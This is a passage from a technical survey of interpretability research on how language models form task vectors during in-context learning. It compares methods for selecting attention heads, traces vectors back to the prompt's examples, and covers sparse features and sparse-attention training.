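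In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the top ten by this measure shared only two or three heads with the top ten by AIE, compared with about half a head expected by chance. The heads chosen by the mean-field method are mostly in layers 6 to 9, while those chosen by patching are mostly in layers 12 to 15. The next table gives zero-shot accuracy when the vector is the plain sum of the chosen heads' average outputs, so that only the choice of heads differs.

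| Task (Gemma-2-2B) | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by mean field |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.38 |

In the past-tense row, a set of ten heads that shared only three with the set chosen by patching did twice as well, which counts against any claim that patching finds *the* heads that carry a task. Part of the gap may come from how the vectors were injected, since the heads chosen by patching reached 0.80 on that task when each head's vector was injected at its own layer. The capitals row counts just as much against the mean-field method, because the heads with the most unusual output were almost useless on that task.

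Subtracting the mean field can also improve a vector built from the heads that patching selects. With r in place of the plain averages, the vector's score rose from 0.57 to 0.82 on antonyms and from 0.47 to 0.87 on the past tense. The plain averages probably do worse because they include what the heads write at any colon, and adding that a second time interferes with the task.

In GPT-J the two methods agree more closely. The mean-field selection contained between four and seven of Todd's ten heads, depending on the task, and the two methods' vectors were about equally accurate on all three tasks tested. Ten heads picked at random scored no more than 0.01, so the choice of heads matters, though more than one set works.

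### Removing heads in random groups

All the methods so far look for heads whose output can bring a task about. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, look for heads that the model cannot do without. They set the output of a random group of heads to zero, measure the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and repeat this with other groups. Then they fit a linear model:

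accuracy ≈ baseline + sum of the effects of the removed heads

Suppose that accuracy is 0.80 with all heads in place, 0.50 without A and B, 0.78 without B and C, and 0.48 without A and C (invented numbers). The drops are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.32. They fit exactly if removing A lowers accuracy by 0.30, removing B has no effect and removing C lowers it by 0.02, so we can work out the effect of each head without removing any head on its own.

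With three heads this saves nothing. The saving comes in a large model where very few heads matter. Bair and colleagues fit the effects with the Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute sizes:

minimise: squared error of the predicted accuracies + λ × sum of |effect|

The penalty drives most of the estimated effects to exactly zero. In theory, the number of measurements needed to find k important heads among N then grows roughly as k log(N/k) instead of in proportion to N. A greedy search tests every head, removes the most important one and starts again. Finding five heads among 1,024 this way takes 5,120 evaluations. Bair and colleagues report comparable results with up to 50 times fewer evaluations.

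Removing as few as five heads lowered performance on a target ability, such as mathematics, by up to 60 per cent and left unrelated abilities largely intact. But the model did poorly when only the task-specific heads were kept and most of the others were removed. These heads are necessary but not sufficient. The AIE, by contrast, is high for heads whose output is enough to help, so the two rankings are not interchangeable.

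The linear fit misses the interaction between a head and its backup. A random group sometimes includes both, which never happens when heads are removed one at a time. The model then does much worse than the heads' separate effects would predict, but the fit treats the difference as noise. Setting outputs to zero also has the drawback that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

### The direction of a head's output

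Another approach is to find the heads whose outputs point in the direction of a concept. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) start with a vector for the concept. This can be a difference between average hidden states, or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few such directions. They score each head by the cosine of the angle between its output and the concept vector, averaged over prompts about the concept, and keep the 3 to 10 heads with the highest scores.

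For the concept "French" in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, the five highest-scoring heads are all in the later part of the network. Multiplying their outputs by −1 reduced the share of French questions that the model answered in French from 85 per cent to under 2 per cent. The score is a cosine, which ignores length, so a head that writes a very short vector in the right direction can score as high as one that writes a long vector. The method also can only find heads for a concept that someone has already turned into a vector.

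Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, use direction to separate two jobs. *Task recognition* means working out which answers are possible, for example that a film review should get "positive" or "negative". *Task learning* means working out which of them fits the query. The final matrix, which produces the logits, holds one vector for every word in the vocabulary. The two scores for a head with output a are:

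recognition = length of the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors

learning = average over wrong labels of a · (vector of right label − vector of wrong label), divided by recognition

Suppose the vector for "positive" is (1, 0), the vector for "negative" is (0, 1), and "positive" is the right answer. A head that writes (2, 2) has a recognition score of 2.8 but a learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head that writes (1, −1) has a recognition score of only 1.4, but its learning score is 2 / 1.4, or about 1.4, because it favours the right label over the wrong one.

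In Llama 3 8B, the top heads for recognition and for learning were largely different, and the recognition heads were in later layers. Yang and colleagues argue that a zero-shot prompt fails mainly because the hidden state is poorly aligned with the space of possible labels, and that the outputs of recognition heads make good task vectors because they improve this alignment. If so, a successful injection on a classification task may show that the vector supplies the list of labels, but reveal much less about whether it carries the rule for choosing among them.

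Todd and colleagues have evidence that a list of likely words is not enough to carry a task with open-ended answers. They converted GPT-J's function vectors directly into word probabilities. The top words for the capitals vector included "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", so the vector contains likely answers. They then built new vectors with nearly the same probabilities for the top 100 words. The new capitals vector scored 58.1 per cent, compared with 83.2 for the original. The new antonym vector scored only 4.8 per cent, compared with 48.2, so the original must carry something besides its most likely outputs.

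Both direction scores measure only what a head writes, while the AIE also includes what later layers do with it. This probably explains some of the difference in depth, because a head in the middle of the network can have a large effect through the layers above it without writing anything that resembles an answer.

| Way of choosing heads | Model runs needed | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
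| Patching (Todd and colleagues) | One per head for each corrupted prompt | Raises the right answer's probability |
| Relevance propagation (Pham and colleagues) | One forward and one backward per prompt | Links the answer to the words that define the task |
| Mean field (Adler and colleagues) | One per prompt, plus a sample of ordinary text | Writes something unusual for that token |
| Compressed sensing (Bair and colleagues) | One benchmark evaluation per random group | Costs accuracy when absent |
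| Concept alignment (Su and colleagues) | One per prompt, given a concept vector | Points in the concept's direction |
| Recognition and learning (Yang and colleagues) | One per prompt, given the labels | Points towards the labels, or towards the right one |

### Where to draw the line

These methods all rank heads, and the researcher must decide how many to keep. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds that most AIE scores cluster at zero, with a long tail of positive values. Most heads are therefore easy to exclude, but there is no clear cutoff among those in the tail.

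Todd and colleagues chose ten heads for GPT-J because accuracy began to level off there on most of 18 tasks, although some tasks continued to improve with more. For larger models they increased the number roughly in proportion to the total number of heads, keeping 20 in Llama 2 7B and 50 in the 13-billion version. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) also chooses the number by experiment and keeps more heads in models that have more. Pham and colleagues keep 20 in each of their models, or between 2 and 3.5 per cent of the total. Su and colleagues found the choice easier for "French", because five scores were well separated from the rest.

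The claim that "ten heads carry the task" depends partly on the researcher's cut-off. A safer claim is that ten heads were enough for most of the effect in GPT-J. Researchers chose 100 heads for Llama 2 70B by scaling up from smaller models, so that figure does not show that a large model needs 100 heads, or that the hundredth contributes anything.

### What the corrupted prompt leaves in

The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads patching can identify. Shuffling the answers breaks the pairing of inputs and outputs but keeps the format and the answers themselves. In an English-to-French prompt, the shuffled answers are still French words, so a head that carries only the information "answer in French" may already carry it in the corrupted run. Patching that head would then change little.

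Shuffling may also fail to hide the task. With shuffled examples, GPT-J still answered 39.1 per cent of queries correctly, and Llama 2 70B answered 52.3 per cent. Adler and colleagues found that on such prompts Gemma-2-2B assigned the right answer an average probability of 0.35 for antonyms and 0.04 for French translation. A patch could therefore add at most 0.65 for antonyms and 0.96 for translation. They consider the AIE ranking noisier on tasks that the model can guess.

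Lack of room cannot be the whole explanation for poor rankings. Translation had the most room of the six tasks, yet the heads chosen for it by patching scored 0.00 when their outputs went into a single layer. One possible reason is the French left in the shuffled answers. Pham and colleagues provide a partial check, because they replace the instruction with unrelated text that is equally probable under the model and doesn't mention French. Heads chosen by patching still failed on translation, but those heads had to serve all tasks at once, so averaging over tasks may have caused the failure.

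*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* uses a different corruption to study abstract patterns. It keeps the vocabulary, layout and target answer but randomises the sequence that reveals the pattern, in both the query and the examples. It discards any corrupted prompt that happens to preserve the pattern. A head that scores high in this test carries information about the pattern, whereas a head that scores high against Pham's unrelated text could carry anything the instruction conveyed, including the language or type of the answer.

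*Causality ≠ Invariance* finds the same top heads whether it patches average head activity from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones or patches within one format. It builds what it calls concept vectors from a different set of heads, those whose activity is most alike across formats.

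## Tracing a task vector back to the examples in the prompt

Ranking attention heads shows which parts of the model write a task vector, but not where in the prompt its contents come from. In "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", the selected heads could take the task from either pair or both, and the second pair may be useful only because the model has already processed the first. To find out, researchers block attention between parts of the prompt and measure how the vector changes.

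### Adding up the examples

Todd and colleagues average each head's output over many prompts, which hides the contribution of any one example. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang and colleagues instead compute a function vector for each prompt, by summing the selected heads' outputs at its last token. They then run the same prompt with a mask on attention, so that the last token can read only one example and the query. The sum of the heads' outputs in this run is that example's own vector. If the examples simply add up, the full vector should be close to a weighted sum:

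v(full prompt) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights minimise the squared distance between the two sides plus a penalty on large weights. Each position in the prompt has one weight, and the same set of weights has to fit a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the mean cosine between the true and rebuilt vectors was at least 0.925, and the mean R², the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, was at least 0.875.

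This could have failed even though a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, because the weights depend on the rest of the prompt. Hiding the other examples could have changed how the heads processed the remaining one.

Wang and colleagues also shuffled the example vectors between prompts, so that the fit had to rebuild one prompt's vector from other prompts' examples. The cosine often still reached 0.80 to 0.85, and R² 0.70 to 0.80, so the cosine of 0.925 should be compared with the shuffled result rather than with zero. Most of what an example contributes is probably common to the task, whatever words the example contains. The rest of the fit depends on having the prompt's own examples. When the researchers scrambled the directions of the example vectors but kept their lengths and the angles between them, the cosine fell to almost zero.

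The rebuilt vector also recovers most of the full vector's accuracy when injected into zero-shot prompts. A smaller check with 20 examples covered two tasks in two Gemma models. The fit was sometimes looser, with an R² as low as 0.69, but the rebuilt vectors still gave 0.82 to 1.12 times the accuracy of the originals.

### What the examples pass to one another

The final colon attends to the position of "small" only after several layers in which that position could attend to "hot" and "cold", so the vector for the second example may contain information from the first. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages. In the lower layers, attention adds information from earlier examples to the representations of later ones (contextualisation). In the middle and upper layers, it combines information about the task from all the examples at the last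 token (aggregation).

They identified these stages by cutting connections between positions. To cut the connection from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values that B gets from A, in every head and layer, with those from a prompt of random words in the same format. They then kept a chosen set of connections, cut the rest and counted how often the model still answered correctly.

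The simplest set of connections lets each answer attend to its own input and the last token attend to the answers and the query, with no connections between examples. In Gemma-2-2B, this kept at least 85 per cent of the full accuracy on copying, past tense and naming an athlete's sport, but less than 60 per cent on capitalisation and capital cities. Restoring some connections between examples brought every task to at least 90 per cent with ten examples. The sets chosen on this model also reached 90 per cent in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

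This is the strict test of sufficiency, but it applies only to positions. All the heads and MLPs at those positions remain in use, so the result shows where information travels but little about which components process it. When Bakalova and colleagues traced the connections to individual heads, they found that the function vector heads mostly carried information from the answers to the last token, which places these heads in the aggregation stage.

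The researchers also tested what information passes along the connections. When the last token read answers from a different prompt for the same task, accuracy stayed high, so the model was relying on the task rather than the particular words. When it read answers from mismatched pairs, such as "France: London", the model failed at four of the five tasks. The exception was matching athletes to sports, where accuracy stayed above 90 per cent of normal even with the wrong sports. For that task, the examples seem to convey only that a person's name comes first and a sport second, and the model supplies the correct sport itself. A task vector can therefore work without containing the rule its name suggests.

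The connections between examples mostly carried information about the type of the inputs or answers, and sometimes about the rule. Without it, the model often just copied the query.

The last token does not seem to rely on finding examples that resemble the query, the way an induction head would. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the queries or keys behind these connections with ones from other valid prompts, which should disrupt any such matching, but accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks.

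### When some examples are ambiguous

The exchange of information between examples matters most when some of them fit more than one task. For instance, "let: let" could be an example of either forming the past tense or copying the word, while "make: made" could only be an example of forming the past tense.

Bakalova and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B ten past-tense examples, seven of them ambiguous. The full model still scored 95 per cent. Without connections between examples, it scored 56 per cent, compared with 93 per cent on ordinary past-tense prompts, and most of its errors were copies. Connecting each input and answer to the one before it raised the score only to 68 per cent. Reaching 89.9 per cent required a larger set of connections, including some through the separators.

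The clear examples might help the model reinterpret the ambiguous ones, or their own activations might change so that they outweigh the ambiguous ones. To find out which, Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the last token read from the ambiguous examples with activations from a prompt where every example was ambiguous. This made little difference. Replacing what the last token read from the clear examples had a drastic effect, even when the replacements came from a prompt with only clear examples. So a clear example isn't much use unless the model processes it alongside the ambiguous ones.

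This result seems strange at first. Because the experiment replaces keys and values together, it cannot show whether a clear example attracts more attention or supplies better content.

Wang and colleagues examined the attention directly by comparing an ordinary run with an isolated run, in which the examples cannot attend to one another and only the last token can attend to them all. On past-tense prompts with three clear examples out of ten, the clear ones received 32 per cent of the selected heads' attention to examples in the isolated run and 61 per cent in the ordinary run. An equal split would give them 30 per cent, so in this case nearly all of the preference depends on the examples attending to one another. In some shorter prompts, the heads gave more attention to clear examples even in the isolated run. Giving the ambiguous examples keys from clear ones removed that preference, so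 the keys must attract the attention.

When all the examples are clear, contact instead evens out the heads' tendency to favour the latest examples. On capital cities with ten examples, it moved the average position of the attention from 5.98 to 5.44, where a perfectly even spread would give 5.5.

The weights in the fitted sum shift similarly. The table gives them for five-example prompts in Gemma-2-2B. In the ambiguous prompts, only the second and fourth examples are clear.

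| Task and run | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities, isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capital cities, ordinary | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous past tense, isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense, ordinary | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

In the last row, the ambiguous third and fifth examples have almost dropped out of the sum.

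### Routing or content

Letting examples attend to one another can change both a head's attention weights and the values it combines, so a better vector need not come from more attention to the clear examples. Wang and colleagues separate the two effects by combining queries and keys from either run with values from either run. They inject each of the four resulting function vectors into zero-shot prompts and measure accuracy.

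Write F(r, c) for the accuracy, where r is 1 if the routing (queries and keys) comes from the ordinary run and 0 if it comes from the isolated run, and c does the same for the content (values). The effect of routing is its average benefit over both kinds of content:

routing effect = ½ [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

The effect of content is calculated the same way, with the roles reversed. As an invented example, suppose accuracy is 0.40 when routing and content both come from the isolated run, 0.65 when only routing comes from the ordinary run, 0.45 when only content does, and 0.75 when both do. Routing adds 0.25 with isolated content and 0.30 with ordinary content, an average of 0.275. Content adds 0.05 with isolated routing and 0.10 with ordinary routing, an average of 0.075. These averages are called Shapley values, and they sum to the total gain of 0.35.

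Wang and colleagues did this for every combination of six models, ten tasks and three prompt lengths, and used two arrangements of the examples in the ambiguous tasks. They counted only effects of at least 0.05.

| Prompts | Routing only | Content only | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 93 | 3 | 53 | 31 | 180 |
| Ordinary | 25 | 5 | 12 | 48 | 90 |

On ambiguous prompts, routing helped in 146 of 180 cases, and content alone helped in only three. This is strong evidence that contact improves the vector mainly by directing attention to informative examples. It may also explain why Bakalova and colleagues' clear examples stopped working when they came from an all-clear prompt. No example has to stand out in such a prompt, so each one's keys probably attract less attention. The effect of content was much less consistent, and changing it sometimes made the vector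 worse.

In more than half of the ordinary cases, contact gave no benefit of that size, whereas Bakalova and colleagues found a large drop on capital cities when they cut the connections between examples. These results may not conflict, because the experiments measure different things. Bakalova and colleagues measure the model's answer to the whole prompt, while Wang and colleagues measure only the vector's effect in a new prompt. Bakalova and colleagues found that earlier inputs also affect the answer through direct connections to the query word, and an injected vector would not necessarily capture that effect.

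The last token's query vector must also contain something that matches the clear examples' keys. Wang and colleagues computed the query vector from altered prompts to see where this match comes from. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples with ones from an unrelated task moved attention away from the clear examples and lowered the vector's accuracy. Replacing the query word mainly reduced the total attention to examples. The exception was capitalisation, where the query word mattered more for which examples the heads preferred. In an exploratory test, examples that copied their inputs or ran the task backwards often produced a query vector that worked about as well as the original. The query vector may therefore reflect the general kind of task more than the exact rule.

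### A vector as one blended example

If a task vector is a sum over examples, adding them together may lose some information about the individual pairs. The blended-example conjecture of Dong and colleagues describes this loss precisely. A small linear case shows where the rank-one limit comes from.

Represent each word as a vector. Given examples x₁ → y₁ to xₙ → yₙ and a query x, a single layer of attention without a softmax can make the prediction

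ŷ = (1/n) [y₁(x₁ · x) + … + yₙ(xₙ · x)]

Each answer counts in proportion to how well its input matches the query. A blended example has one input and one answer, x̄ = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and ȳ = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ, so the prediction becomes

ŷ = ȳ(x̄ · x)

The query now affects only the size of the prediction and its sign, because every prediction is a multiple of ȳ.

A prompt for the task of switching a letter's case might contain two examples, a → A and A → a, with "a" represented as (1, 0) and "A" as (0, 1). When the examples are kept separate, the query "a" matches only the first input, so the prediction correctly points towards "A". Blending the two examples equally gives x̄ = (½, ½) and ȳ = (½, ½), and both queries then give (¼, ¼). The two letters score the same, so the prediction favours neither. Unequal positive weights don't help, because they favour the same letter for both queries,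 which makes one of the two answers wrong.

Llama 7B's vector scored close to chance on letter case. On the same model, Dong and colleagues also combined several ordinary tasks with their inverses, so a prompt might contain both "go → going" and "running → run".

| Two-way task | Vector, forwards only | Vector, backwards only | Vector, both ways | Examples, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
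| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Present and past tense | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The vector did worse than the examples in every row. The French and past-tense rows are poor evidence of a special limit on vectors, since the model gets only about half the answers right even with the examples in the prompt. The "-ing" row is much better evidence, because the model does well with the examples and loses about half of that accuracy with the vector. Copying a letter, which the linear argument does allow, scored 0.98 with the vector.

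Taken literally, however, the linear argument implies that the queries "a" and "b" should both give multiples of the same vector, so a blended example could not even turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B". Real task vectors do this with an accuracy of 0.91, so the later layers must be adding something that the linear model lacks. This is most likely a rule for capital letters that they learned in training and that the vector only has to trigger.

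Another possible explanation for the failures is that each example contributes support for a task, rather than a copy of its own input and answer. In the case-switching prompt, half the examples would then support "make it a capital" and half "make it lower case". The sum of these contributions would contain both tasks, but no information about when to use each. Dong and colleagues report that the vector often gives the right letter in the wrong case, which both explanations predict.

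Wang and colleagues prove a result that fits this second explanation. Their one-layer model keeps the softmax, has nonlinear MLPs, and must choose between two possible tasks. If it is trained to the best possible solution and does better than chance, all clear examples of a task produce the same vector, and the model gives less attention to ambiguous examples whenever clear ones are present. This model is as artificial as the linear one, but its predictions are closer to what Wang and colleagues measured in real models.

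If one vector is worth one example, several vectors should be worth more. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama 13B by injecting a different vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt. With four examples, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2 per cent without injection, 70.4 per cent with one vector and 72.5 per cent with a vector at every arrow. The 2.1-point gain over a single vector fits the prediction but is too small to be strong evidence for it.

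### When a vector forms at all

Some models that learn from examples have no task vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch to find out when one appears. In their main task, each prompt has its own hidden list of six numbers, w, and contains pairs of an input x and its answer w · x. The model has to predict the answer for a new x.

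A three-layer model learned to do this, and a vector extracted from it carried much of the task. When the vector replaced the examples, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The vector was nearly always in the second layer.

Whether a task vector formed depended on the prompt format used in training. One formed when each answer directly followed its input and the prompt began with a special token. When a separator came between input and answer, like the arrow in Hendel's prompts, the researchers found no sign of one. They suggest that a language model has learned what an arrow means and uses it as a place to summarise the task, while for a model trained from scratch the arrow is just an extra position.

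Within a prompt, the vector tended to be clearest just before further examples stopped reducing the error. In several settings, this was around the fourth example, after which the vector became less useful. The model still did the task well, apparently because the task information had spread across the context.

Depth had a similar effect. Models with three to five layers had the clearest vectors, but a vector extracted from an eight-layer model did little better than guessing. The eight-layer model could still learn from examples, so a failed extraction is not evidence that a model has failed to learn a task.

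It is possible to make a vector form by training for it. Yang, Lin and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

loss = error with the examples + error on the query alone with the vector injected

The vector comes from a layer fixed in advance. With this term, the eight-layer models did nearly as well with the vector as with the examples, as long as the layer was not too early. They also did better on some unfamiliar prompts, such as those where the rule changed partway through. The experiment used tiny models and artificial problems, and training on varied text may encourage task vectors in language models in ways that it does not reproduce.

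### Splitting a vector into sparse features

The experiments so far treat each example's contribution as a single vector. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) break task vectors into sparse features, the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. They mainly use the 18-layer Gemma-1 2B and compute each task vector by averaging the hidden states at the arrows after layer 12.

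Putting a task vector straight through the autoencoder gives poor results. It returns more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the vector rebuilt from them is less effective. One reason is that the autoencoder learned from single hidden states, and an average of many is an unusual input for it. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore use a procedure that they call task vector cleaning:

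1. Run the task vector through the autoencoder to get a starting weight for each feature.
2. Rebuild a vector from the weighted features and add it to the hidden state at the arrow in a batch of 24 zero-shot prompts.
3. Compute the loss: −log p(right answer) + λ × sum of |weights|.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower this loss, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the number of nonzero weights has stayed the same for 50 rounds.

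The second term of the loss pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. In Gemma-1 2B, cleaning removed about 70 per cent of the active features and kept or improved the vector's effect. Cleaning also worked on Phi-3 and two Gemma 2 models, removing 50 to 80 per cent of the active features.

The caution about learned task vectors applies to cleaned ones too, although the procedure at least starts from the model's own vector. Many of the surviving features also make sense in ordinary text, which the loss does not require. For example, one feature from the antonym vector activates at "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second word of the pair.

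Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In few-shot prompts, about 90 per cent of their total activity occurs at the arrows, just before the model answers. Adding one such feature to a zero-shot prompt usually improved performance on its own task and had little effect on unrelated ones. Translation tasks shared a general feature for translating and needed another to specify the language.

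### From detecting a task to executing it

To find out what activates the execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for a circuit made of sparse features. They used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the answers and kept the features with the largest effects. They scored a candidate circuit C by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with all the candidate features set to zero. A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Circuits of 500 nodes, where a node is one feature at one type of token, averaged about 0.6. That is a modest score for a large circuit, and the search covered only layers 10 to 17. However, the circuits were fairly specific to their tasks. Removing enough of one task's features to lower its faithfulness to 0.3 mostly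 left other tasks intact, except for closely related ones.

The circuits also contained another group of features, which become active after a task has been completed. About 97 per cent of their activity falls on the answers in the examples. Kharlapenko and colleagues call them task-detection features. The most useful ones for steering were in layer 11, just before the execution features. To test them without real examples, the researchers put a meaningless pair before the query and added a detection feature at the pair's answer. This improved performance, usually on the task that feature detects.

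Some of these features may not detect the task itself. The feature for naming the country of a place is also active on country names in ordinary news text, such as "Bulgaria" in a phrase about the Bulgarian president, where no place is paired with its country. It may respond to the type of the answer rather than the relation. Similarly, in Bakalova and colleagues' experiment, the answers given for the athletes only had to be sports and did not have to match the athletes.

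To test whether detection features activate execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues took the strongest feature of each kind for every task. They removed the detection feature's direction from the hidden states, held the attention patterns fixed and measured how much the execution feature's activity fell. For most tasks it fell substantially, and because the attention patterns were fixed, the drop must have come from a change in the information the heads carried. The link was weak for naming a person's profession and for turning a verb into its "-ing" form, so those tasks may depend on other features.

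This gives a plausible route from the examples to the task vector, but the circuit combines the answers of all the examples into one group, so it cannot show whether one example changes how the model processes the next. Bakalova and colleagues kept the examples separate for this reason.

The evidence that execution features are necessary is also weaker than the evidence that they are sufficient. When Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted these features at the arrows of few-shot prompts, accuracy fell on many tasks besides the intended one. Subtracting features with no clear connection to any task lowered accuracy considerably too.

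## Making attention sparse enough to trace

Wang and colleagues found that when the examples in a prompt can attend to one another, the task vector improves mainly because the selected heads attend to different places. Explaining a task vector therefore also requires explaining attention, but an ordinary model has too many attention links to follow one by one. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. On a text of 64 tokens, each head has 2,080 links, for a total of almost 300,000 across the model, and the softmax gives each link a weight above zero.

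### Why ordinary attention patterns attribute poorly

Small attention weights are hard to dismiss because together they can outweigh a large one, as in the earlier example of a head reading from the final colon. Deleting every weight below some threshold can also remove important links. Each link contributes its weight multiplied by a value vector, so a weight of 0.04 on a long value vector can matter more than a weight of 0.32 on a short one.

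Large attention weights can also mislead. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, study the attention sink, the disproportionately high attention that transformers commonly give to the first position of a text. They find it in ordinary prose, mathematics and code, so a large weight on the first token is little evidence about the task. Information also often passes between two positions through many heads at once, and then no single head's attention pattern describes the connection.

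The debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions began before most researchers had turned to large language models, and it mostly concerned recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered. They also found very different attention patterns that gave equivalent predictions. If a model would have made the same prediction with another pattern, it is hard to call the original pattern the reason for that prediction.

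Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model and not the attention weights alone. They proposed four tests:

- Give every word the same weight. If accuracy doesn't fall, attention was doing little on that dataset and there is nothing to explain.
- Train the model from several random starting points, to see how much its attention varies anyway.
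- Freeze the attention weights and use them in a simpler model, to see whether they carry useful information.
- Train a whole model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention.

Alternative patterns existed but performed poorly when frozen and reused, so Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), they partly accepted the finding about weak correlations and focused their criticism on the experiment with alternative patterns. Neither side's evidence supports treating an attention pattern as an explanation by itself. Attention patterns are a reasonable source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening.

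### Sparsity for speed and sparsity for interpretation

Most work on sparse attention aims to save computation, since the number of links between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. Some methods restrict each token's attention to a fixed window of nearby tokens. Top-k attention keeps only the k highest-scoring positions for each query.

These methods reduce the computation needed for long texts, but they don't necessarily make the model's processing of short ones easier to understand. If k is 2,000, top-k attention removes nothing from a ten-token prompt. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that a good k is hard to choose, and that a fixed k stops the model from using more links in one head than in another as the context requires. A head needs only one link to copy a word but may need ten to combine ten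 examples.

### A gate on every link

Draye and colleagues, who first posted their work in December 2025, take a trained model and train it further until nearly all its links are exactly zero. They put a gate on each link, which is either open or closed. For a head reading from position i to an earlier position j, with query vector q and key vector k,

gate(i, j) = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), and 0 otherwise

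where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The head then computes its attention weights with a softmax as usual, and multiplies each one by its gate:

output at i = sum over j of gate(i, j) × softmax weight(i, j) × value vector at j

The gate uses the queries and keys that the model already has, so the original weights fit into the new architecture without any changes.

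In the earlier example, "cold" and "small" had scores of 2 and the other eight positions had scores of 0. GPT-2's query vectors have 64 entries, so its softmax scores are dot products divided by 8. The gate uses the undivided dot products, which would be 16 and 0 here. A gate almost always opens at 16 and opens half the time at 0, so the head has about six open links on average. If further training lowers the eight zero dot products to −8, each of those gates opens about three times in 10,000 runs, and the average falls to just over two open links. The softmax still gives each of the eight positions a weight of about 0.02, but a closed gate sets that weight to zero.

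Because the gates act after the softmax, "cold" and "small" keep their weights of 0.42 each, which add up to 0.83 before rounding rather than 1. A head can therefore give every token zero weight, which an ordinary softmax doesn't allow. An ordinary head has to put its weight somewhere even when there is no useful information to read, and the first token may be a harmless place for it. This may be why the attention sink largely disappears in the sparse GPT-2, where attention to the first token drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 on.

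A random choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so Draye and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the choice with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

### Holding the loss near a target

The training penalises the expected number of open links, which is the sum of all the gate probabilities. On its own this penalty would close every gate, so Draye and colleagues set a limit on how much worse the model may get at predicting text:

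minimise: expected open links, subject to loss ≤ τ

The loss is the average of −log p(next token), and τ is a target slightly above the original model's loss. To solve this they introduce a multiplier λ and train on

expected open links + λ × (loss − τ)

Each round first adjusts the model's weights to lower this quantity and then adjusts λ to raise it. While the loss is above the target, λ grows, and accurate prediction counts for more. Once the loss falls below the target, λ shrinks and the pressure to close gates dominates, so training removes links until the loss is back at the target. When OLMo's loss jumped at around 100,000 steps, the pressure to close gates eased automatically and the model recovered. Draye and colleagues also found that adding a term to keep the sparse model's predictions close to the original's helped.

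| Model | Original loss | Target | Final loss | Links still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, is the largest the researchers tried. They say the original loss was retained, which is nearly right. A rise of 0.021 in loss means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token fell by about 2 per cent, and OLMo's rise of 0.047 corresponds to a fall of almost 5 per cent. OLMo's benchmark scores stayed close to the original's. The procedure took 7 days on one GPU for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo, which is feasible for a university group.

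### Addition with and without the penalty

To see how such a penalty affects the algorithm a model learns, Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers. Each had four layers with one attention head per layer. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other was trained from scratch with gates and a fixed penalty on open links.

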